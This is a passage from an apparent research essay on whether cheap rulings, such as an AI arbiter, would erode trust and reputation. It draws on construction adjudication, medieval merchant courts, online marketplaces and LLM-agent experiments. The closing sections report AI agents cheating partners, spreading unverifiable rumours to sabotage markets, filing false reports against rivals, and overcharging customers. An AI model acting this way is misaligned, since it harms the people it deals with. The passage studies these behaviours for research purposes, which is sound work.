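The cheapest procedure, however, has attracted few users. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors offers a decision with brief reasons within 14 days for claims under £20,000, with no site visit and costs capped at £1,000 before tax. About 2 per cent of the institution's 1,340 referrals, or roughly 27 cases, used it. Some small builders may never have heard of it, and they would still have to prepare a case. Others may prefer losing a few thousand pounds to losing future work from the same client. An AI arbiter would cost even less and could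 help with the paperwork, but it would not remove that worry about future work.

### Winning because of a missed notice

Many British construction adjudications have little to do with the quality of the work. Suppose a contractor asks for £400,000 for a month's work and the client thinks it is worth £300,000. If the client wants to pay less than the contractor asked, it must send a formal notice by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, it owes the full £400,000 for now, whatever the work is worth. The adjudicator only has to check whether a valid notice arrived on time.

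Builders call this a "smash-and-grab" claim, and 63 per cent of respondents in 2024 named it among the most common kinds. The client can later ask an adjudicator to decide what the work was worth, but it has to pay the £400,000 first. If the contractor has gone bankrupt by then, the client may never recover the extra £100,000. Judges have upheld the rule that the client must pay first because the law is meant to keep money flowing to the firms that do the work.

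The result shows that when rulings are quick, parties have reason to fight over facts that are easy to prove, such as the date on a notice, rather than facts that are much harder to prove, such as the value of half-finished pipework. An AI arbiter could settle a claim about the date in seconds. It could also prevent the claim by reminding the client of the deadline, unless the client had held back the notice on purpose, as Francombe suggests some may do.

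Strict notice requirements also make leniency risky. Respondents most often blamed disputes on poor contract administration. A claims consultant from Northern Ireland told Nazzini and Godhe that suppliers and subcontractors neglect it because they fear a formal notice will damage the relationship and lose them work. So they keep quiet when a client changes the plans or delays them, and the problem surfaces later as a dispute. Cotton merchants can be relaxed with each other and still rely on the written terms afterwards, but a British subcontractor who is equally relaxed may lack the record he needs. If an arbiter logged changes and delays automatically, the subcontractor would not have to choose between protecting himself and seeming difficult.

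In the 2023 survey, 76 per cent of respondents opposed changing the law to stop smash-and-grab claims. But the surveys mainly reach surveyors, solicitors and claims consultants, many of whom earn part of their living from adjudication. Clients who have lost such claims, and had to pay sums like £400,000 because of a late email, might have answered differently.

### Provisional decisions that last

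People who lose in adjudication seldom start again in court, even though an adjudicator has only a few weeks to decide what a court might examine for a year. In the 2024 survey, 52 per cent of respondents said that none of the adjudicated disputes they knew of in the past year had gone on to litigation or arbitration, and another 18 per cent put the share below 5 per cent.

A loser can also refuse to pay, which forces the winner to ask a court to enforce the decision. The court will generally do so even if the adjudicator was wrong, unless the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or treated one side unfairly. Between October 2011 and 2024, the specialist court gave 219 reported judgments on enforcement. Among these disputes, which are only the ones fought to a judgment, it enforced 77 per cent of the decisions in full, 3 per cent in part and 20 per cent not at all. King's College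 London compared the 43 refusals it had counted by 2023 with 19,896 referrals over the same period, which gives a failure rate of 0.22 per cent. The true rate may differ, because some referrals never produce a decision and some judgments go unreported.

Nazzini takes the small number of further proceedings as a sign that most decisions are at least reasonable. That is probably part of the explanation, since a builder who thought a decision outrageous would have a strong reason to fight on. But cost must matter too, and quick decisions may end disputes in Britain partly because the next step is slow and expensive. A firm that has just spent £30,000 on an adjudication may accept a mediocre result if a trial would cost £200,000. Forethought's arbiter would offer a deeper review for a small fee, so the losing side would have less reason to accept its first decision.

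The same losers may not think the process was fair. Nazzini and Kalisz found that 40 per cent of respondents who were not mainly adjudicators had at some time suspected an adjudicator of favouring the other side, usually because of a connection with that side or its advisers. Courts have rarely found actual bias, but a firm that pays while believing the adjudicator was its opponent's friend is unlikely to feel goodwill towards either of them.

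### Do they work together again?

The King's reports give detailed figures on fees, delays and enforcement but little information about what happens between the two firms afterwards. The most direct evidence is weak and comes from a questionnaire sent to 44 main contractors and subcontractors, described in a column in Bdaily (2013), a British business news site. Subcontractors were more likely to think the relationship could survive an adjudication. Main contractors were less willing to work again with a firm that had brought a case against them. The study concluded that adjudication can severely damage relationships, and the columnist, who favours mediation, agreed.

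The sample is tiny, and what people say about grudges may not match whom they hire, but the difference between the two groups is plausible. A subcontractor who refers a dispute usually wants money he believes he has earned, and may regard the case as ordinary business. The main contractor has to pay, and also decides whom to invite to bid for the next project. If subcontractors expect not to be invited, those who depend on a single customer will benefit least from a legal right to a quick ruling. This agrees with the Northern Irish consultant's remark about notices.

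Counting how many firms work together after an adjudication would not settle how adjudication affects working relationships. As in the cotton trade, many firms probably bring a case only when the relationship is already over. The right to adjudicate may also change how firms behave when nobody uses it. A main contractor might pay on time because it knows the subcontractor could refer a dispute at any time, and the two might get on better as a result.

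The gaps in the British law would allow a better test. For instance, the right to adjudication covers steelwork on many building sites but not steelwork that supports machinery at a power station. Researchers could compare steel firms and their customers in both settings, though some power-station contracts may include adjudication voluntarily. They would need to look at all these partnerships, including those without a formal dispute, and record how often the firms sign another contract, do extra work before the paperwork arrives, or let a missed deadline pass.

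## Would reputation still matter if every dispute ended in a ruling?

When an arbiter publishes its rulings, people outside a dispute learn something about the loser. If the arbiter can't make the loser pay, those people can enforce the ruling by refusing to deal with the loser, so cheap rulings make reputation more powerful. If the arbiter can collect the award, strangers become safer to deal with and a good reputation matters less. In both cases, firms would still need a good reputation to be trusted on matters that nobody can prove.

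### A judge who could not make anyone pay

Medieval merchants often traded with people from distant towns whom they might never see again, and no state could punish a cheat who had gone home. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge who could not force anyone to pay damages could still keep these merchants honest.

In their model, each deal is a prisoner's dilemma in which two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. Nobody meets the same partner twice, so victims cannot punish cheats themselves. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, a cheat's next partner could punish him instead. But when traders know only about their own deals, this is impossible, so they all cheat. The judge, called the law merchant, solves this problem in six steps.

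1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid award on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. Either can pay to complain, but only if he checked the record first.
4. The judge finds out what happened and makes an award to any honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The loser pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any award that remains unpaid, and other traders refuse to deal with the person who owes it.

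Let Q be the price of a check, C the cost of complaining, J the award, and g the extra profit from cheating. If the loser can hand over money without any loss on the way, the system works when

J ≥ g, J ≥ C and J ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The award must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make a claim worth the victim's trouble, but no larger than the value of all the loser's future trade. With g = 2, Q = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, the award can be at most 3.6.

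| Cost of complaining | Awards that keep traders honest |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 to 3.6 |
| 4 | none |

In the last row, a victim would complain only for an award of at least 4, but a cheat would leave the market rather than pay more than 3.6. Victims therefore don't complain, the judge has nothing to record, and a cheat's record looks as clean as anyone else's. When complaining costs little, a clean record shows that a trader has left no victim unpaid, because an unpaid victim would have complained. Complaining must cost even less if wealth is hard to transfer. If half of what the loser gives up is lost in the transfer, for example because he has to sell land in a hurry, the victim can receive at most 1.8, and a complaint that costs 2 is no longer worth making.

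While the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains. Traders' only cost is Q, which they pay before every deal. A cheap automated arbiter could therefore help both by making the threat of a complaint believable and by searching the record for almost nothing. Checking a partner's record also helps deter cheats who might otherwise harm somebody else, so each trader would like to leave the checking to others. The third step addresses this problem by having the judge hear complaints only from traders who checked, and cheaper checks would also solve it.

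A judge who keeps the record can also abuse it. He might demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report an unpaid award that doesn't exist. In one version of the model, traders refuse because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time, and the judge gains nothing by driving away customers. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop him from taking money to hide a real unpaid award.

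The medieval fairs of Champagne, which partly inspired the model, are poor evidence that such a system worked. Edwards and Ogilvie found in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* also mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves noted that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. The model's logic doesn't depend on this history, but the history should make us less confident that a judge with no force behind him could manage a large market.

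### Getting more out of a weak concern for reputation

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a merchant dealt honestly, but they can easily check whether he paid an award. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that institutions in general work by adding a duty that is easy to check to one that is hard to check. Its example is the communal forests of rural Japan, where each villager was tempted to take too much wood and the others could rarely catch him. So villages hired "detectives" to find and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes, but his neighbours would probably notice, and he had a good reputation to lose.

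In their model, people sometimes have to decide whether to repay a stranger's trust, and at other times whether to contribute to an institution that watches for cheats and punishes them. Their only reward for doing either is that others may trust them later. Suppose repaying trust costs 0.3, being trusted is worth 2, half of all encounters involve trust, and future partners hear about a quarter of those. At best, a person repays trust only if

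δ ≥ 0.3/(0.25 × 0.5 × 2) = 1.2.

The threshold for repaying trust is 1.2, and δ is always below 1, so everybody cheats. But if a contribution costs only 0.1 and future partners hear about three quarters of contributions, the threshold for contributing is 0.1/(0.75 × 0.5 × 2), or about 0.13, so all but the most impatient people contribute. If nine in ten do, and the institution turns each unit it receives into three units of fines and monitoring, the threshold for repaying trust falls to about 0.25, which gives even people who care only a little about their reputation a strong reason to be honest.

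The leverage disappears if the institution is inefficient. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' simulations, an institution that produced only a third of a unit of incentives for each unit it received made little difference. Even an efficient institution needs enough patient people to support it, and it is slightly wasteful where people already cooperate easily.

An AI arbiter should be efficient, since a full investigation would cost only a few dollars. Firms would still have to support it by giving honest evidence, paying awards and refusing to deal with firms that don't. This would cost them less than careful work in a foundry, and others could see it more easily. An arbiter that paid every award out of escrow would need less of this support and so be more robust, but firms would lose an easy way to show that they are reliable.

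### When a guarantee takes reputation's place

States eventually took over from private judges in much of Europe. Milgrom and colleagues point out that once officials could seize a merchant's goods or jail him, traders could in principle stop keeping track of one another. Escrow has the same effect, but only up to the amount deposited.

eBay gives a badge to sellers with a good record, and it later added a guarantee for buyers whose purchases went wrong. Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that the guarantee reduced the extra price that badged sellers could charge. Sellers' quality nevertheless improved, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. They estimate that the guarantee raised total welfare by 2.9 per cent.

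Sellers improved even though a good reputation earned them less. A made-up example shows how both can happen. An item is worth 100 to the buyer if it is as described and nothing if it isn't. Badged sellers deliver the item as described 98 per cent of the time, and other sellers 90 per cent. The guarantee refunds the price in nine out of ten failures.

| | Badged seller | Other seller | Difference |
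|---|---|---|---|
| Most a buyer will pay, no guarantee | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| Most a buyer will pay, with guarantee | 99.8 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| What the seller keeps on average, if the seller pays refunds | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| What the seller keeps on average, if the platform pays refunds | 99.8 | 98.9 | 0.9 |

The guarantee almost eliminates the badge's price advantage. But if sellers pay the refunds, good work is worth as much to them as before, because they gain by avoiding refunds instead of charging more. If the platform pays the refunds, most of the reward for good work disappears.

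eBay generally charges refunds to the seller at fault. Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart, reimbursed buyers itself, and its results were much worse. From October 2001 it covered purchases up to 3,000 yuan, which included 98 per cent of completed sales. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped paying the first 100. A buyer who had paid 500 yuan could then recover 400, and one who had paid 100 could recover nothing. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, used these differences to compare stronger and weaker protection. Where protection was stronger, sellers received less positive feedback and more official warnings, and the market had fewer sellers and listings.

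Cai and colleagues explain this by arguing that protected buyers are willing to pay more, and that higher prices attract dishonest sellers into the market more than they attract honest ones. The extra warnings could also have come from buyers complaining more once they could claim money. That is less likely to explain the drop in positive feedback, because feedback did not affect claims. However, a study by Roberts, cited by Cai and colleagues, found that buyer protection on an American website for tractors and farm machinery did not replace sellers' reputations. Buyers there may have doubted that the protection would pay out.

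### Neighbours who stopped meeting

Most buyers and sellers on these sites were already strangers, so they had few personal ties to lose. The closest field evidence on the loss of existing ties comes from lending in India. In *Changes in Social Network Structure*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when microfinance companies, which make small loans to poor households, arrived in places where people had mostly borrowed from each other.

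One lender planned to enter 75 villages in Karnataka but had reached only 43 when an industry crisis stopped it. In 2006 and again in 2012, researchers asked villagers whom they borrowed from, lent to, visited, prayed with and asked for advice. The chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11 per cent in the villages the lender entered, compared with those it never reached. In Hyderabad, another lender entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, two years before the rest. All lending stopped in 2010, but two years later the chance of a tie was still 22 per cent lower in the neighbourhoods entered first.

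The most surprising losses were among people who probably never took a loan. In Karnataka, an existing tie between two households that were both unlikely to borrow was 5.8 percentage points more likely to disappear where the company had arrived. Villagers lost sources of advice as well as money. Unlikely borrowers also borrowed less from informal sources, and in Hyderabad their spending rose and fell more closely with their income. Likely borrowers there saw little change.

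Banerjee and colleagues' explanation is that people keep up friendships by going to the same places, such as the town square or a tea shop. Some people with new loans have less need to go. The others then find fewer people there who might help them, so they go less often too and stop running into each other.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The company in Karnataka did not choose its villages at random, and the overall fall in ties is not quite statistically significant in either study. The result for unlikely borrowers is statistically stronger, and Banerjee and colleagues found the pattern in Karnataka before they looked for it in Hyderabad.

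This study is more relevant to the worry about cheap adjudication than most studies of courts and mediators, because the researchers recorded the ties themselves. They also included people who did not use the new service, and found that the damage outlasted the service. Something similar could happen among firms. If large pump makers stop going to trade dinners because an arbiter makes it safe to buy from strangers, small foundries will meet fewer potential customers there. The loss would be worst for foundries whose main strength is careful work that no arbiter can verify.

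But a loan replaces something neighbours used to provide, whereas a ruling does not supply cash, an ox or a spare furnace. Rulings could even make people more willing to lend these things, since they would be more likely to get them back. Microfinance borrowers also had to make weekly repayments, which may have left them with less to lend to friends, and an arbiter would not have that effect. Formal services do not always weaken informal ties, either. Banerjee and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya in which savings accounts increased the money people gave each other, and one in Nepal in which households with new accounts were less likely to lose ties. They also cite contrary evidence from Vietnam, where the lack of legal enforcement helped to sustain informal lending between firms. That finding may be more relevant here because it concerns enforcement itself.

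### What should go on the record?

The law merchant recorded only unpaid awards, so a trader who cheated and then paid kept a clean record. That record is enough in the model because the judge always discovers the truth and every cheat loses at least what he gained. A real arbiter would miss some breaches. If it can prove only one in three, a firm that gains 2 from each breach and pays an award of 2 when it loses will be 4 ahead after three breaches. A public count of the awards the firm has paid would help others avoid it.

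Publishing every ruling would also change which disputes end in one. In the earlier settlement example with cheap rulings, the pump maker wanted at least 64 and the foundry would pay no more than 51. Suppose a public defeat would also cost the foundry 30 in lost business. The foundry still thinks it has an even chance of losing, so it will now pay up to 66, which is enough to settle. The pump maker gets its money, but no ruling is published. A foundry that privately settles ten valid claims a year would then have the same public record as one that never had a complaint.

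If all rulings were secret, a firm could cheat one customer after another without any of them knowing about the others. Firms would also have no past cases to help predict rulings. The arbiter could avoid much of this by publishing its reasons without names, and naming a firm only if it refused to pay or kept losing. An honest foundry that had one bad month could then pay what it owed without being publicly named.

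Even a complete record would show only what an arbiter can establish. eBay faced a similar choice between buyers' ratings and measures such as fast shipping when it redesigned its seller badge in 2016. According to an interview with the researchers in the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay thought the old badge was unfair because it relied heavily on reviews, which could reflect things outside sellers' control. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, report that the redesign removed most consumer reports from the criteria. They write that ratings are closer to what buyers care about, but sellers may put in less effort if they can lose the badge through bad luck. Measures such as fast shipping, they add, are fairer to sellers but leave out much of a buyer's experience.

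A record of rulings would have the same limitation. It could show that a foundry delivers on time and pays what it owes, but not that it warns customers early about a problem or works through a weekend to help one. If cheap rulings made nearly every foundry punctual, the record would not help a pump maker choose between them. The pump maker would have to ask other customers what each foundry is like to work with, much as cotton merchants rely on gossip. A reputation for keeping contracts would then be worth little, but a reputation for goodwill might be worth more than it is now.

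### Could false complaints swamp the record?

In the law merchant model, the judge never makes a mistake, so a false complaint only costs the person who brings it. If complaining is almost free and the arbiter sometimes errs, false complaints can be worth bringing because they may win money or damage a competitor.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deals, ten sellers cheat and every victim complains. The arbiter upholds nine in ten true complaints and one in twenty false ones. The table shows how much outsiders could learn from a list of complaints and from a list of rulings against sellers.

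| False complaints | Share of all complaints that are true | Share of rulings against sellers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 9% | 64% |
| 900 | 1% | 17% |

A list of rulings is far more reliable than a list of complaints, so an arbiter should not publish a complaint before deciding the case. But if bots complained about almost every deal, most rulings against sellers would be wrong. A more accurate arbiter that upheld only one false complaint in a thousand would be correct in about 91 per cent of its rulings against sellers, even in the last row.

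Fear of retaliation can distort a record in the opposite direction, by keeping true complaints off it. Until eBay banned the practice in May 2008, sellers could leave negative feedback about buyers, and some did so in revenge for bad reviews. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan) found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after the ban. An arbiter that checks the evidence would make baseless retaliation harder while still letting sellers complain about buyers who had misbehaved.

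Marketplaces have also had to protect sellers from buyers. eBay (2019) promised sellers protection against inaccurate feedback and against buyers who returned used or damaged goods. Eachnet went further and put the accuser's own reputation at risk. Its staff investigated each complaint and publicly warned the trader at fault, but they could also publicly warn anyone who had made a malicious accusation. A trader with three warnings had to leave the site.

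A penalty like this would do little to stop someone who could come back under another name. Eachnet checked every trader's government identity card, which made it harder to abandon a bad record and open a new account. An automated arbiter that lets AI agents file complaints would need to know which person or firm is behind each one. Otherwise, one dishonest firm could file thousands of claims, each under a different name.

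## What happens when AI agents are given arbiters, contracts or sanctions?

AI agents that buy and sell for firms would get into disputes. In experiments, agents told to maximise their own payoff mostly cheat when nothing enforces a deal, and they cooperate most when a program guarantees that both sides will keep it. In one study, such agents given a court for complaints ended up worse off than those that could only talk. Hardly anyone has tested whether enforcement weakens the trust that agents build by dealing with each other.

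Most of these agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The experimenter describes a game in words, and the model replies with a move and usually its reasons. This makes it easy to test the same agent under many sets of rules, which is hard to do with a person.

### Four ways to hold a deal together

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games and told each model to maximise its own points. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the foundry's table. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the seller who named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to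 pay into a pot that grows by half before they split it equally. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns.

The agents played each game once with no support, and then under four mechanisms. With repetition, the same agents kept playing each other and could see the last three rounds. The discount factor was 0.8, well above the 0.5 that the foundry's payoffs require. With reputation, agents met new partners every round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version also showed how the partners' past partners had behaved, which can help distinguish an agent that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat.

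A delegated mediator is a neutral program that players can let move for them. It follows a rule published in advance, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, otherwise cheat". Under that rule, nobody can exploit an agent that delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent delegates and the other stays out, the one that stays out gets at most 1, instead of the 2 it would have got by delegating. Game theorists call this program a mediator, although it doesn't help anyone reach an agreement.

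A contract here is a set of payments that depend on the players' moves. Suppose a player who cheats in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2. If the partner cooperates, cheating earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. If the partner cheats, cheating earns 1 and cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. So cooperating is better whatever the partner does. For both contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator.

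The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everybody cheats and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
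| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Delegated mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, nearly every model cheated nearly every time. Contracts worked best on average, but two agents that met repeatedly did almost as well without them in the prisoner's dilemma, and better in the trust game. Repeated play did worse than contracts mainly in the traveller's dilemma and in three-player games. Based on these results, the foundry's agent and the pump maker's agent might manage a simple relationship without an enforcer.

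Agents cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, and a longer record of past conduct reduced cooperation slightly further. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. A public record of rulings may therefore discipline agents like these less than it would discipline merchants.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players, so the differences come from how well the agents use them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate when delegating would have earned them more. The researchers then simulated a population where models that earn more become more common. The average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Once the weaker players had gone, the agents could cooperate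 with a regular partner without a contract.

Contracts helped less in the stag hunt, a game where cooperating is best as long as the other player also cooperates. Agents averaged 3.67 points with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 when they could see a partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may have been too complicated for the weaker models.

These contracts are an extreme case of cheap enforcement, because the program enforces them with a complete record of every move, without error and at no charge. The terms can still be difficult to write when the two sides are in different positions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents negotiate their own contracts, ranging from formal terms to ordinary language, and found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

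### A market with a complaints court

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a setup closer to a real market, with 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each could make one of three goods and needed the other two. Making a unit cost 1, and consuming a needed unit was worth 3. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods and send nothing back. Agents could also message each other, post public warnings, and look up how each past partner had behaved.

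The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. Ng and Shen added simple programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table gives the average honest agent's total utility over the rounds.

| Added to talk | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated mediator | Carries out the swap if both sides delegate | 359 | 1556 |
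| Choice of neighbours | Agents can cut ties and ask for new ones | 339 | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator | Warns, fines and then suspends frequent cheats | 318 | 1288 |
| Nothing | Agents can only talk | 318 | 1209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed deal pays the other 6 | 271 | 1130 |
| Reputation scores | Everyone sees every agent's score | 283 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | Victims can file against cheats | 206 | 852 |
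| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms left honest agents worse off than talk alone. The court, which comes closest to adjudication, ranked second from the bottom. An agent paid 1 to file a complaint, and an adjudicator then checked the public record of trades. A guilty agent paid 5, and the victim received 3. An agent that filed a false or invalid complaint paid another 2. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from filing complaints, so cheats rarely faced a penalty.

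On these terms, a victim gains 2 by filing a successful complaint and loses 3 by filing a failed one, so filing is worthwhile on average if the chance of winning is above 60 per cent. A victim whose loss is on the public record should be almost certain to win, so these agents seem to have complained less often than their instructions called for. The penalty was also too small to deter large thefts. A cheat that keeps two units it owed and swaps them elsewhere for goods worth 3 each gains 6, which is more than it would pay even if every victim complained.

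Honest agents did much worse with the court than without one, and low use does not explain this, since a court that nobody uses should leave the market as it was. They were already about a third behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the built-in cheats arrived. Perhaps the agents traded less because they feared complaints. Or perhaps they warned each other less because they assumed the court would deal with cheats, which would be a form of crowding out. But Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

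A later run by Ng and Shen suggests that luck may have a large effect on the results. They replaced the built-in cheats with agents told to sabotage the market, and the first version of those instructions raised honest agents' total by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen think the clumsy saboteurs accidentally provided more trade. But if the rise was chance, the 7 per cent gap between contracts and talk means very little. The shortfalls of 30 per cent with the court and 43 per cent with sanctions are harder to attribute to chance.

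Contracts failed here mainly because agents had to propose a new one for every trade, wait for a signature and then deliver. The other side rejected or ignored about 30 per cent of the 4,817 contracts, and agents broke 21 per cent of those that fell due. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, one vote settled the terms for the whole game.

The delegated mediator did best, but it worked more like escrow than arbitration. It ensured that either both sides of a swap went through or neither did, and it judged no disputes. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because its instructions described delegating as agents' "strongest tool against defection". The regulator did punish cheating, but it monitored every trade rather than waiting for complaints. The market with a regulator performed as well as the market with only talk in the first 50 rounds, and it held steady as the cheats arrived while the talk-only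 market declined.

Automatic enforcement worked better than enforcement that a victim had to start. That may not hold for people, who can't overlook a lapse when a program imposes every penalty. The agents had few honest mistakes to forgive, because cheating in this market was a deliberate move.

### Did the guarantee drive out trust?

With the mediator available, agents still made 42 per cent of their trades directly, and none of those ended in cheating. This is hard to reconcile with the fallback effect. A free guarantee lets two agents that have fallen out trade as well as two that trust each other, so v_F equals v_R in the enforcement condition. Agents then lose nothing from a breakdown, and any gain from cheating should be enough to make them break a direct deal.

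Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating in direct trades. Agents may also have sent doubtful partners to the mediator and dealt directly with those with clean records. A neighbour that had been cheated could also refuse to trade at all, so the cheat's fallback was worse than in the model. Whatever the reason, agents in this one run still did plenty of trade on trust when a perfect guarantee was available.

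Saboteurs found another way to damage that trust. Their most effective messages cited a real trade and added a motive that nobody could check, such as a claim that a neighbour was saving its best terms for somebody else. The mediator could guarantee a delivery but could not counter rumours about intentions. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents were 28.5 per cent lower than with the simple cheats. Honest agents' total over the whole run fell by 13.3 per cent, though the market kept working.

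### Who pays to punish?

Ng and Shen blame the poor result of costly sanctions on agents that left the punishing to others. An earlier experiment by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, is consistent with this explanation. Seven agents received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Each round they chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Punishing cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Rewarding cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1.

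| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents gave about as much as people but almost never punished anyone, so they probably could not have dealt with a determined cheat. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, often produced explicit arguments for contributing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. That conclusion fits newer models less well, because Tewolde and colleagues later found that they cheat in single games with or without reasoning.

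With an automated arbiter, volunteers would no longer need to punish breaches, but somebody would still have to report them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied how dishonest agents use the power to report. Their agents competed as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing firms, and could report rivals for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were honest. In some runs, the other half were told to win by any means. In other runs, they were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets.

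The badly trained models abused the reports when it helped them, although nobody had taught them to. As marketers and chatbots, they filed false reports to get rid of rivals. When any report was enough to remove an agent, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. As fishing firms, the same models mostly reported real offenders, because a rival's overfishing left fewer fish for them.

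Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for handling reports across 12 combinations of market and dishonest agent. In the table, a score of 1 means a rule was no better than chance at removing dishonest agents and sparing honest ones.

| What follows a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The accused is out at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
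| The same check, and a failed report removes its author | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports count by the author's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing the author of any failed report worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The last rule never had the highest peak but was first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It gives an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports a reliability of

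(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. Everyone starts at two thirds. With k = 3, one rejected report cuts that to one third, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. After two rejected reports it needs 18. An agent below its starting score can't trigger a check alone, so the platform saves the cost of investigating people who cry wolf. Ng and Shen's court charged the same fine for every failed complaint. A rising charge might have discouraged habitual liars without frightening off a victim who had never filed before.

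### Rules for a dishonest expert

Courts can't punish cheating that nobody can prove. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this problem in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using a market for expert services such as car repairs. Four experts competed for four customers, all of them GPT-5.1 agents. Each customer had either a big or a small fault and couldn't tell which. An expensive repair fixed both kinds and a cheap one fixed only the small kind, so an expert could do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.

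When the agents met only once and no rules applied, customers stayed away unless the experts had instructions to maximise the joint payoff. When experts had liability, meaning they had to fix the fault, every customer took part. Experts without instructions to consider the customer still overcharged whenever they could, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down, and customers returned even to experts that kept cheating them. Erlei and Meub compared these markets with an earlier laboratory study of people. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

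| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, selfish | GPT-5.1, cares only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Experts must charge for the repair they did | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Customers can recognise experts | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Making the repair verifiable helped people but badly hurt agents with no stated goal. In theory, customers can work out from the prices of the two repairs which one an expert would rather sell. The GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked at how low the prices were, so they never used the new information. An arbiter's designers therefore can't assume that a rule that works for people will work for agents, or that agents will respond as game theory predicts.

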